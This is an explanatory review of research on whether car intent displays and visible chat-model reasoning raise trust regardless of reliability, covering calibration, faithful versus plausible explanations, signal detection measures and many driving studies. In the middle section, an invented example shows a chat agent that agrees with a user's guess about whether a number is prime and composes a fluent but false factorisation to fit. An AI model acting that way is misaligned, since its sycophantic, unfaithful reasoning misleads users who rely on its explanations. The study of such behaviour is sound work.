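# Intent displays and visible reasoning: do they raise trust regardless of reliability?

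## What does it mean for a display to raise trust without reliability?

An intent display is any signal that shows people what a machine perceives or is about to do. In an automated car, it is usually a screen that shows nearby people and vehicles as coloured shapes and the path ahead as a line. Chat agents, which run on language models (programs that generate text), offer something similar in words. The model generates a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its answer, and the user sees either the trace or a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version. Designers hope that such displays will help people decide when to depend on a machine, but critics suspect that they raise trust whether or not the machine works well.

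In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues built an unusually complete car display for an online study. They filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and overlaid graphics as if on the windscreen. Pedestrians and cyclists appeared in red, other vehicles in blue, and signposts in yellow. A circle above each person showed their predicted intention: dark blue for crossing the street, light blue for staying on the pavement, and yellow where the software could not determine it. Rows of arrows showed where the other vehicles and the car itself would go, turning from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. Neural networks detected the objects and predicted the pedestrians' intentions. The researchers knew of no purely camera-based method for predicting vehicles' paths, so they added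 the arrows by hand in a video editor, and viewers had no obvious way to tell which parts of the display came from working software.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied visible reasoning by showing each participant a picture, a short description of a situation, and a verdict that the conduct was acceptable or unacceptable. Participants also saw a chain of reasoning, from a model that handles images and text, that led from what was in the picture to the moral conclusion. The researchers had planted an error in three of the four versions of this reasoning.

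The car's graphics and the model's sentences add to the basic output, such as braking or a one-word verdict. They may provide evidence about whether to rely on the machine this time, or they may only make it seem competent.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing trust from reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on, accepting an answer or stepping into the road. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention may or may not lead to action. An operator who trusts the controller may still work by hand because she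 is very sure of her own skill, and one who has no time to switch it on cannot rely on it. People can also rely heavily on something they say they trust little, as the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did with AI.

People rely on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. This is overreliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See call the fit between trust and a machine's capabilities calibration. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.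 They also define resolution as how finely trust separates one level of capability from another. If people trust a car that fails at one in five crossings almost as much as a car that handles nearly every crossing, resolution is poor, even if their average level of trust is about right.

Trust can match a system's capability by luck, so *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust by its cause. A "contract" is the particular thing a person trusts the system to do, such as classifying correctly or treating applicants of different races alike. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it has the capability to keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this capability causes it, so that changing the capability would, at least in principle, change the trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

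Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, because a large budget pays for both, so someone who trusts the model because of its interface will often turn out to be right. But if a software update made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, that person would trust it just as much, which means the trust was unwarranted even before the update. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust, since the first can occur without the second.

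None of this is an argument against displays themselves. Jacovi and colleagues describe two honest ways to gain trust: extrinsic trust comes from a track record, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, and intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies for her advice. Lee and See's first recommendation is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also recommend showing a machine's intermediate results in a form its operators can understand, which is roughly what the graphics in Ulm were meant to do.

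### Correct, faithful and plausible

According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning process and finds that it matches their idea of how such a decision should be made. A reasoning trace that merely looks like good reasoning matches the user's idea without showing the model's true process.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

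An invented example shows that the correctness of an answer, the plausibility of its explanation and the faithfulness of that explanation can vary separately. Someone asks a chat agent whether 221 is a prime number and remarks that it probably isn't. The agent prints "221 = 13 × 17, so it is not prime." The answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, but if the model simply agrees with whatever the user suggests and composes the arithmetic to fit, the explanation is unfaithful. If the user asks the same question about 223, which is prime, and makes the same remark, the agent prints an equally fluent factorisation. The answer is now wrong, and the explanation is still unfaithful, yet still plausible to anyone who does not do the multiplication. If the agent instead printed "the user suggested that it is not prime, so the answer is not prime," the explanation would be faithful but unconvincing,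 even though the answer would be correct for 221.

Cars allow the same combinations. A path on the screen may look smooth and sensible while the controller steers by a different one.

Post-hoc explanations, which are justifications written after the answer has been fixed, are especially prone to this. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text that accompanies the model's decision. This training rewards plausibility but does not ensure faithfulness. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case when someone acts on the explanation itself. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the reasons given for it, and takes those to be the model's actual reasons. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies the distinction to reasoning traces,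 which often read like a logical derivation but do not reliably show how the model reached its answer.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so asking people for their opinion of it measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

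An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its classification of a text by highlighting random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Yet users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, and do better at their task. Someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer needs a display whose appearance varies with correctness. Faithfulness is one way to achieve this, but it is essential for the judge, who needs the true reasons.

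### Three tests of detachment

Trust is detached from reliability to the extent that factors other than reliability change it. Experiments can look for this in three ways, which provide evidence of different strength.

The *addition test* holds the machine's performance fixed and adds a display. Some participants watch a ride without graphics, others watch the same ride with them, and the researchers compare trust. A difference between the groups therefore comes from the display. The test doesn't measure whether people trust more than they should. They may have trusted too little at the start, or the display may have given them useful information. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice. An explanation then reveals that the model is more likely to be right about some groups of cases than others, as a credit-scoring model might be for some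 groups of applicants. The model's overall accuracy has not changed, but a user can now anticipate where it will be right, and has good reason to trust it there.

The *worsening test* comes closer to the definition of warrant. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness, then measuring trust again. Researchers can handicap the model, improve it or even replace it with an oracle that is always right. How far trust moves indicates how much of it was warranted. To test a display, researchers can run this protocol once with the display and once without it. Suppose trust falls by two points on a seven-point scale when the system without the display gets worse, but by only half a point when the system with the display gets worse by the same amount. The display has then made trust less responsive to the decline.

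Researchers can also make the display worse without changing the machine, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the screen while the car still stops for her. The result is harder to interpret because it depends on what the display represents. If viewers believe the screen shows what the car detects, a missing pedestrian suggests that the car failed to detect her, and their trust should fall. But if only the graphics are at fault, that fall leaves them trusting a reliable car too little. Time complicates both kinds of experiment. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, so the effect of a fault spreads over time, and in a short session where nobody sees the machine fail, participants have no failure to respond to.

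The *substitution test* keeps a display's look but replaces its content, swapping computed highlights for random ones or the reasoning for fluent but irrelevant text. If trust stays as high as before, it came from the display's form, whereas a drop means people were using the content. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from several experiments, including one on spotting fake hotel reviews that had such a condition, with a random heat map beside the system's verdict. As in the punctuation example, content can be unfaithful to the model's process and still informative about its correctness, so swapping in unfaithful text does not necessarily remove the information that helps a reader decide.

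All three tests need something at stake. Jacovi and colleagues treat risk as a precondition of trust and argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose a chat agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right. Users either accept each answer or reject it and choose the opposite. The invented figures below compare users who see only the answers with users who also see display A or display B. The agent gives all users the same answers.

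| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | All answers accepted | Good decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 30 | 25 | 55 | 55 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Display A | 40 | 36 | 76 | 54 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| Display B | 40 | 15 | 55 | 75 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Displays A and B both raise the right acceptance rate, the share of correct outputs that people accept, from 60% to 80%. An experimenter who looked only at correct outputs would rate them equal. The wrong acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that people accept, starts at 50%; A raises it to 72%, and B lowers it to 30%.

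The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying faint sounds and now use wherever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the user with some degree of conviction. Right answers feel more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two separate things then determine behaviour: how far apart right and wrong answers lie on the scale of conviction, and where the user has put the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which for acceptance of a system's answers read:

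d′ = z(right acceptance) − z(wrong acceptance)

c = −½ [z(right acceptance) + z(wrong acceptance)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives zero, higher rates give positive values, and lower rates give negative values. The number d′ measures discrimination, which is how well people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is zero when they cannot tell them apart. The criterion c measures acceptance bias, which is a readiness to accept outputs whether or not they are correct. It is zero when people favour neither response and negative when they lean towards accepting.

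Without a display, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.25 and c is −0.13. With display A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.72) is 0.58, so d′ is almost unchanged at 0.26, but c falls to −0.71. Users of display A are no better at spotting errors but are much more willing to say yes. With display B, the wrong acceptance rate of 30% gives z = −0.52, so d′ rises to 1.37, while c is −0.16, close to its value without a display. Display B works like the explanation that Jacovi and colleagues imagine for their coin-flip model, in that the system is no more reliable but its users can better tell when to believe it.

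Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if conviction follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of answer, and that plain accept-or-reject data cannot show whether this holds. Graded ratings can be used to check it. With fifty answers of each kind, the standard error of each d′ in the table is roughly a quarter of a point, so the 0.01 difference between no display and display A is well within sampling error. Most importantly, d′ can be calculated only if some outputs are wrong. If the car never errs, or the agent is always right, an experiment can measure how often people accept right outputs but not how often they accept wrong ones.

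A questionnaire cannot replace these counts. Users of both displays might well report more trust, those with A because the agent impresses them and those with B because they have learned when it is right. If average trust rose from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale in each group, researchers could not tell the groups apart by their scores. Even good questionnaires have this limit. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a recently validated twelve-item trust scale and a three-item short form, both of which respond when researchers alter a system's trustworthiness, but it still concludes that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment.

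Counting how often people follow the system does not solve the problem either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the general point that how often people adopt advice does not show whether adopting it was appropriate. In the table, users of display B accept 55 answers, the same number as users without a display, even though the display raises good decisions from 55 to 75. For this sort of reason, Park and colleagues separately measured whether people flagged an error in the reasoning, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

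Display A can help when the agent is usually right. It gained nothing in the example because the agent was right only half the time, so extra acceptances were about as likely to be mistakes as not. If the agent were right in 80 cases out of 100 and every acceptance rate stayed the same, users without a display would make 58 good decisions and users of display A about 70, with almost no gain in discrimination. The improvement comes from accepting good answers that users without a display turn down. (Users of display B would make 78 good decisions, and someone who accepted everything would make 80.) If the agent were right in only 20 cases, display A would reduce good decisions from 52 to about 38. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formal model of advice-taking: being more willing to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and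 can hurt them when the person is more accurate. In the ten datasets they analysed, people mostly erred by accepting too little advice. More trust helps people like that, even if it comes from a display that gives no information about which answers are right. That trust is still unwarranted in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, and the gain lasts only as long as the system stays good.

Counting all errors equally is also less suitable when some errors do much more harm than others. Some automated vehicles have an external light or text display that tells pedestrians whether the vehicle will yield. A pedestrian who wrongly believes the display may be hit, whereas wrongly doubting it causes a delay of a few seconds. A display that made pedestrians more willing to cross could therefore increase the share of correct decisions and still do more harm than good.

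## Do people trust a car more when it shows what it sees and plans?

Sometimes they do, but it seems to depend on how well the display makes the car appear to work. Most of the experiments add graphics or a voice and measure trust with a questionnaire. Trust rose in several simulated rides with flawless displays. When a real, imperfect recognition system produced the graphics, trust mostly did not change, and in the largest experiment one kind of display lowered it.

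### Detection, prediction and planning

An automated car combines input from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), maps and satellite positioning into a model of its surroundings. It then works in three stages. Detection finds relevant objects, such as pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Prediction estimates what the pedestrians and vehicles will do next, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Manoeuvre planning uses both to choose the car's path. Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. If the software misses a pedestrian, it doesn't predict her movements or leave room for her when it plans the path.

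Designers show detection, prediction and planning in different ways. For detection they often use semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", so the display can tint a cyclist's whole outline. The tint also reveals uncertainty without an extra symbol, because an object that the software misses stays uncoloured, and one that it finds in one frame and loses in the next flickers. For prediction, Colley and colleagues marked pedestrians' intentions but not their paths in the Ulm video, because planning depends mainly on whether someone will cross. They used the same arrows for the car's own planned path as for other vehicles' predicted paths.

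Much simpler displays can cover the same stages. An indicator light shows one part of the plan. A strip of lights below the windscreen can glow in the direction of a hazard, and a line of text such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street" shows both what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

### Simulated rides with flawless displays

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a Stanford simulator, in a car that braked by itself when an obstacle appeared. About a second before the car braked, one group heard a "how" message ("Car is braking"), another heard a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

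The students then rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The combined score averaged 24.32 among those who had heard a reason and 21.35 among those who had not, and only the "why" message had a significant effect on the score. Koo and colleagues interpret the higher score as greater trust, but the measure is loose, since a car can be dominant without being trustworthy.

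The "how" message is the closer of the two to a plain statement of intent, and students who heard it alone drove worst. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suspect that the "how" message alone encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, even for the steering, which it did not control. The combined message produced the safest driving but also made drivers more anxious, and people liked a different version best.

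*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) tested two animated displays in a simulated self-driving car. The researchers parked a Volkswagen Passat in a garage, projected films of city driving onto the wall in front of it, and reflected graphics off a pane of acrylic so that they seemed to float above the bonnet. Thirty people each took three seven-minute rides. One ride showed a "world in miniature", a small animated model of the road and nearby traffic based on Tesla's display. Another showed a cartoon chauffeur who glanced at hazards and turned round to smile. The third, the baseline, showed only the car's indicators. The researchers had driven the filmed routes themselves and animated the graphics to match, so there was no autopilot whose abilities the displays could reveal.

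Right after each ride, trust averaged 2.9 for the miniature world, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the indicators, on a scale from 0 to 4. These differences were not statistically significant. When participants rated all three displays side by side at the end, they rated the miniature world higher than both the indicators (p < .001) and the chauffeur (p = .024), and the chauffeur higher than the indicators (p = .039). The abstract reports no significant difference between the chauffeur and the baseline indicators, but this is true only of the ratings after each ride. Haeuslschmid and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to participants having seen all the alternatives by the end and being able to reflect on them. A passenger in an ordinary car has no alternatives to compare, so the earlier ratings are probably the better guide to how a display affects trust in use.

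Eighteen of the thirty participants wanted the miniature world in their own car, six chose the chauffeur, four chose the indicators, and two wanted no visualisation. Some participants said they felt safer without any.

The clearest rise in trust comes from a virtual reality study, *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021). Twenty people rode through a simulated city in which a child, a blind person and a dog crossed unexpectedly in front of the car. Each person took one ride without a display and four with different displays: a text warning on a small area of the windscreen, a light strip pointing towards the hazard, a circle drawn around the hazard, and a view that coloured surrounding objects by the priority the car gave them. Trust averaged 3.80 without a display and between 5.41 and 5.69 with one. It did not differ significantly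 among the four displays, so an inexpensive light strip did about as well as graphics across the whole windscreen.

The displays also improved opinions of things they did not show. Participants rated the car's braking and acceleration 4.05 out of 6 without a display and 5.00 with the circle, although the car drove identically on every ride. They also thought better of its developers. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves impressions of others.

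Some of the added confidence was justified. When asked how far ahead the car recognised a hazard, participants guessed 4.5 metres on average after the bare ride and about 9.5 metres after the ride with text warnings. The correct answer was 17 metres, so the warnings made their guesses more accurate, though still too low. Part of the effect may come from the procedure. Before the ride, everyone read a description of each display, including a notice that the bare ride would show nothing in critical situations, which made the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious.

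Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) found a weaker version of the same result in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. Thirty-two people watched 50-second videos of a simulated ride in which the graphics tinted objects without errors. Trust averaged 5.17 when road users and signs were tinted directly on the windscreen, against 4.29 with no display, a difference that just missed significance (p = .051). Showing the graphics on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard had a smaller effect on trust. Viewers also assumed the car was worse at recognising things the graphics left out. They judged it significantly worse at recognising signs when the windscreen tinted only road users than when it tinted both.

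### Real footage and imperfect recognition

For a second study, Colley, Eder and colleagues replaced the simulation with film of a real drive through Ulm and ran a recognition network over it. The tints now flickered and sometimes missed their object. Forty-one people watched the film with and without the tints. Their trust averaged 3.32 with them and 3.31 without.

Participants' overall trust in the car stayed the same, but they felt much more aware of the situation with the graphics (21.02 against 16.61 on a standard questionnaire). They also rated the car's object recognition higher, though not its steering or speed control. An unchanged average can hide increases and decreases in individual people's trust. One viewer said that the graphics had revealed how poor the recognition still was, and added, "Without any visualization I definitely trusted the system more".

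In their 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues showed or hid detection, prediction and the planned path independently. This 2×2×2 design produced eight versions of the same recorded ride that differed only in their graphics, from no graphics to all three kinds. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one version, about 27 per version, and imagined sitting in the car. The researchers could also compare everyone who saw a given kind of display with everyone who did not, about half the sample in each group.

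Participants rated their agreement with two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", from 1 to 5. Those who saw the car's planned path averaged 3.11, compared with 3.54 for those who did not (p = .001), a gap of slightly under half a standard deviation. The graphic that most directly shows what the car is about to do lowered trust, while showing detections or predictions had no significant effect. No two of the eight versions differed significantly in trust when compared pair by pair, so the effect was significant only when groups were pooled.

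This may be because people find arrows that bend around nothing visible more confusing than a road with no arrows. Participants who saw the planned path without the detections found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear than those who saw neither, while adding the path to the detections made the reasons clearer. But the trust scores don't show this pattern, so this explanation is a guess.

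The prediction graphics, meaning the circles over pedestrians and the arrows for other vehicles, did most damage to the car's reputation:

| Average rating | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Car recognises all pedestrians perfectly (1–7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Car recognises all vehicles perfectly (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| Mental effort of watching (1–20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
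| Too many visualisations (1–7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |

People who saw the predictions thought the car was worse at recognising pedestrians, which depends on detection rather than prediction. They also thought it steered slightly worse, although it followed exactly the same path through the town. Colley and colleagues suggest another halo effect, this time negative. Viewers form their own expectations of what a pedestrian will do, and they can disagree with the car when a circle's colour indicates something else. Some of the predictions were also wrong. Participants who saw the predictions were more inclined to think they would have driven better than the car.

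Colley and colleagues conclude that people overtrust automated cars. Almost no display produced better ratings than the plain film, so they reason that viewers either knew the technology well and already trusted it the right amount, or trusted a car whose workings they did not understand. They think the first explanation is unlikely because participants reported only moderate interest in automated vehicles. They add that ratings fell when viewers saw the real output of current algorithms, including flicker and errors.

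This argument is weaker than the data behind it. Like other addition tests, the experiment did not measure the car's real reliability, so it cannot show that people had trusted the car too much. The networks that produced the tints and circles analysed a phone recording after the drive and never controlled a car, and the arrows came from a video editor. The researchers argue that their software was probably better than what a car can run on board, since it had unlimited time, but it also lacked radar and lidar. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of honest disclosure from the effect of clutter, because the graphics that exposed errors also crowded the picture and took effort to follow. Ratings may have fallen because viewers disliked the graphics, not because they learned anything about the car.

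The wording of the questions gives better evidence of overtrust. Participants rated their agreement that the car recognises all pedestrians "in every situation perfectly", and those who saw no predictions averaged 5.65 out of 7. No existing car is that reliable. Some participants may only have meant that the car made no visible mistake in the film, but taken literally, their ratings show overtrust, and the predictions reduced it.

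A partial repetition did not find the same drop. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, showed 76 people both the plain film and the version with all the graphics. Trust averaged 3.07 and 3.22 respectively, a difference well within what chance could produce, and ratings of pedestrian recognition and steering barely changed. Mental effort rose again, from 9.54 to 12.03. In a second study, 22 people uploaded traffic videos that they thought would challenge an automated car, then saw the software's detections and predictions drawn on the videos. They felt more aware of the situation and trusted the technology about as much as before.

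Comparing a car that shows everything with one that shows nothing cannot isolate the effect of showing the planned path, and the evidence on that effect conflicts. Jansen and colleagues cite a later experiment by Colley's group in which showing the path raised trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) also cites a finding that showing the path raised trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths added to cognitive load. The 2022 result therefore does not justify a general rule that showing a car's plan makes people wary of it.

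In these experiments, displays raised trust when researchers had animated them to be correct, but mostly had no effect when a real network produced them. Graphics quality may not explain the whole difference, because the virtual-reality rides were also more immersive and featured emergencies, and the questionnaires varied. If the pattern holds, a manufacturer's design choices could strongly affect trust. Colley and colleagues doubt that companies would show customers a display that exposes their software's weaknesses. A version that smooths over the flicker would look more like the simulated displays, however well the software worked.

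### Passengers on public roads

*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, describes two simulator experiments with voice alerts and two experiments with a visual display in a car on public roads. Advance alerts of both kinds eased drivers' anxiety and increased their alertness, sense of control and trust, but too much information overwhelmed them. Timing also seems to matter. *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, a DBusiness article, quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, whose group found that explanations build trust only when they come before the car acts. Jansen and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in a real vehicle that passengers believed to be automated. Detection graphics made the car easier to understand and more enjoyable, and passengers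 considered the graphics useful.

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers who have a screen but no driver to ask. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 riders in China, aged 19 to 29, and took 22 rides themselves. Some riders liked seeing the exact route because it reassured them that the car would not take a detour to raise the fare. This is a sensible use of a display, since passengers can check the route shown against the streets outside.

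Other messages were harder to use. One rider saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what they meant or whether to worry. Another was in a robotaxi that met a second one at a turn. Neither moved for what he estimated was ten or twenty minutes, while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. This was accurate, but it didn't explain that the other car was probably waiting for his. During one of the researchers' own rides, the car slowed down so much that the passenger panicked, searched for an emergency button and eventually reached customer service through an icon on the screen. A remote operator stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened.

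One rider's experience shows how trust can follow accuracy when people get feedback. Her app would estimate a five-minute wait, and the car would arrive in ten. After this had happened enough times, she began booking a few minutes early. She had taken 67 rides and could check every estimate against a clock. Passengers have no comparable way to check a display of detected pedestrians, because they would have to notice the ones it leaves out.

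We can't tell from interviews like these how much trust a screen adds, because every rider also experienced the driving, the price and the novelty. Surveys of Tesla owners have a similar problem. Owners chose the car, have watched it succeed and fail for months, and all have a screen, so there is no comparable group without one.

### What people say and what they do

Studies that use filmed drives are limited because participants cannot brake and have nothing to lose. Haeuslschmid and colleagues note that their participants knew they were in no danger, no matter how realistic the garage setup felt. Hypothetical choices have the same limit. In virtual reality, Colley, Krauß and colleagues found that people were more willing to leave the car in control during emergencies when it had a display, but these participants had no controls and could not have taken over.

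In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) also measured behaviour. Thirty people sat in a simulated car that steered itself along a motorway while they searched for letters on a touchscreen. Sometimes a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and they had to take over and go round it. They earned points for finding letters, lost points for getting too close to an obstacle, and competed for cash. On one drive the car gave no warning. On another a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead", and on a third it added either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

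Both kinds of message raised trust on the questionnaire, from 27.8 without messages to 30.6 and 31.3, and the two did not differ significantly. People also watched the road less with messages, about 12% of the time instead of 18%. This was reasonable in the simulator, because a warning preceded every stopped vehicle. On a road where one warning in fifty failed to come, watching the road that little would be overreliance, but the questionnaire score would look the same.

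People waited 9.9 seconds after a stopped car appeared before taking the wheel when the voice told them what to do, but only 8.0 seconds when it just announced the obstacle, although they reported nearly the same trust on both drives. Petersen and colleagues treat the longer wait as a sign of greater trust, but people may simply have been following the instruction, since "Take control now" came about nine seconds after the obstacle appeared. With the shorter message, they typically acted before the voice had spoken. A two-second delay at motorway speed can determine whether a car hits something. Neither the trust score nor the delay by itself explains why people waited.

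Most of these experiments also gave people only a few minutes with each display. A display that reassures people on the first ride may annoy them or go unnoticed by the fiftieth. One of the virtual-reality participants suggested shrinking the graphics to a strip of lights once a passenger trusts the car. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* followed 74 people over three days, which is long for this field but still much shorter than the time people own a car.

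In the film and virtual-reality studies, moreover, the car completed every ride safely, so the results contain no wrong acceptance rate and no d′.

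## What happens to trust when a vehicle's display is wrong?

In the rides described so far, the car's behavior never contradicted its display. Other researchers have planted errors in the spoken explanations for passengers and in the lights that signal to pedestrians. Trust dropped sharply when people noticed an error, but most of it soon came back. People's behavior before they noticed the error was more worrying.

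### Wrong words from a car that drives well

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each through a simulated city, shown in a virtual-reality headset. A voice named objects on the road and gave reasons for the car's actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." On one ride the explanations were specific, and only one of the 22 was wrong, calling a car a van. On another they were just as specific, but 12 of the 24 were wrong. The voice might describe a pedestrian as a cyclist, or say the car was moving because a traffic light was off when the light was green. On the remaining ride the explanations were vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign", pedestrians "road users", and all other moving things "vehicles". The order of the rides varied from person to person. The car obeyed the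 traffic rules throughout and never hit anything.

| Average per ride | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe (1–7) | 4.93 | 3.86 | 4.89 |
| Felt anxious (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.93 | 2.81 |
| Felt like taking over (1–7) | 3.31 | 3.87 | 2.79 |
| Presses of a "confused, anxious or unsafe" button | 1.64 | 4.90 | 2.26 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious with 50% errors than with 5%, and they pressed the button three times as often. Their wish to take over did not differ significantly between the two rides.

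The car drove equally well, so its driving gave passengers no reason to lose confidence, but their unease was still sensible. The researchers had introduced the voice as explaining the car's planned decisions, and a passenger who hears that a green light is off may reasonably worry about the next junction. Omeiza and colleagues similarly note that bicycles and motorcycles look alike but move differently, so in denser traffic a wrong label could lead to a wrong manoeuvre. In this experiment, however, the researchers had edited the errors into the explanations, and no faulty recognition system was steering the car. As with the pedestrian deleted from a screen in the first section, only the display got worse, but passengers could not know that.

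Some participants still judged the car by its driving. One stayed calm through the ride with 50% errors because the car did not speed. Another found the false explanations slightly worrying but still felt safe.

The vague ride left people about as comfortable as the nearly correct one. One passenger said of the general terms that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". Vague explanations contain fewer details to get wrong, so a car that mistakes a van for a bus, or a green light for one that is off, gives the same explanation as a car that gets both right. Passengers' confidence therefore cannot reflect that part of the car's accuracy. However, six people found the vague explanations unintelligible, and seven complained about their timing.

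The results do not support the claim in the article's abstract that vague explanations which hid errors made people feel less safe. The vague ride scored only 0.04 points below the nearly correct one, and the difference was not significant in the pairwise test. It scored a full point above the ride with 50% errors, but that difference was not significant either, so the evidence that vagueness protected the feeling of safety is weaker than the averages suggest. The evidence is stronger for anxiety, which was significantly lower on the vague ride than on the ride with 50% errors (p = .003). The article also lists the vague ride's error rate as zero in one place and as undefined in another, so it is unclear how many errors the explanations hid, if any. Each ride also took a different route, which may explain some of the differences.

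### One false signal in twelve crossings

Unlike passengers without controls, who can only feel uneasy, pedestrians have to decide whether to walk. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people cross a virtual street twelve times each. A waste container blocking the pavement and a banknote in the middle of the road gave them reasons to step off the kerb. A car approached at 30 km/h with a symbol on its front grille. A green walking figure meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. For nine people the symbol was always right. The other nine saw one mismatch, on their ninth crossing, when the car either showed the hand but stopped or showed the green figure but kept going.

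On all 207 crossings with a correct symbol, people did what it indicated. On the nine where the symbol did not match the car's behavior, everyone waited, following the more cautious of the two cues. Those who saw the hand on a stopping car told the experimenter that the hand had held them back. Those who saw the green figure on a car that kept going presumably noticed that the car was not slowing down.

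Felt safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all fell steeply on the ninth crossing and recovered on the tenth. Holländer and colleagues also compare the two groups over all twelve crossings, find significant differences in safety and confidence, and conclude that even a single malfunction severely affects both. But only the dip on the ninth crossing is evidence of harm, because over all twelve crossings the group with the mismatch gave the *higher* ratings (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5 for safety, and 4.01 against 3.56 for confidence), and eight of each person's twelve ratings came before anything had gone wrong.

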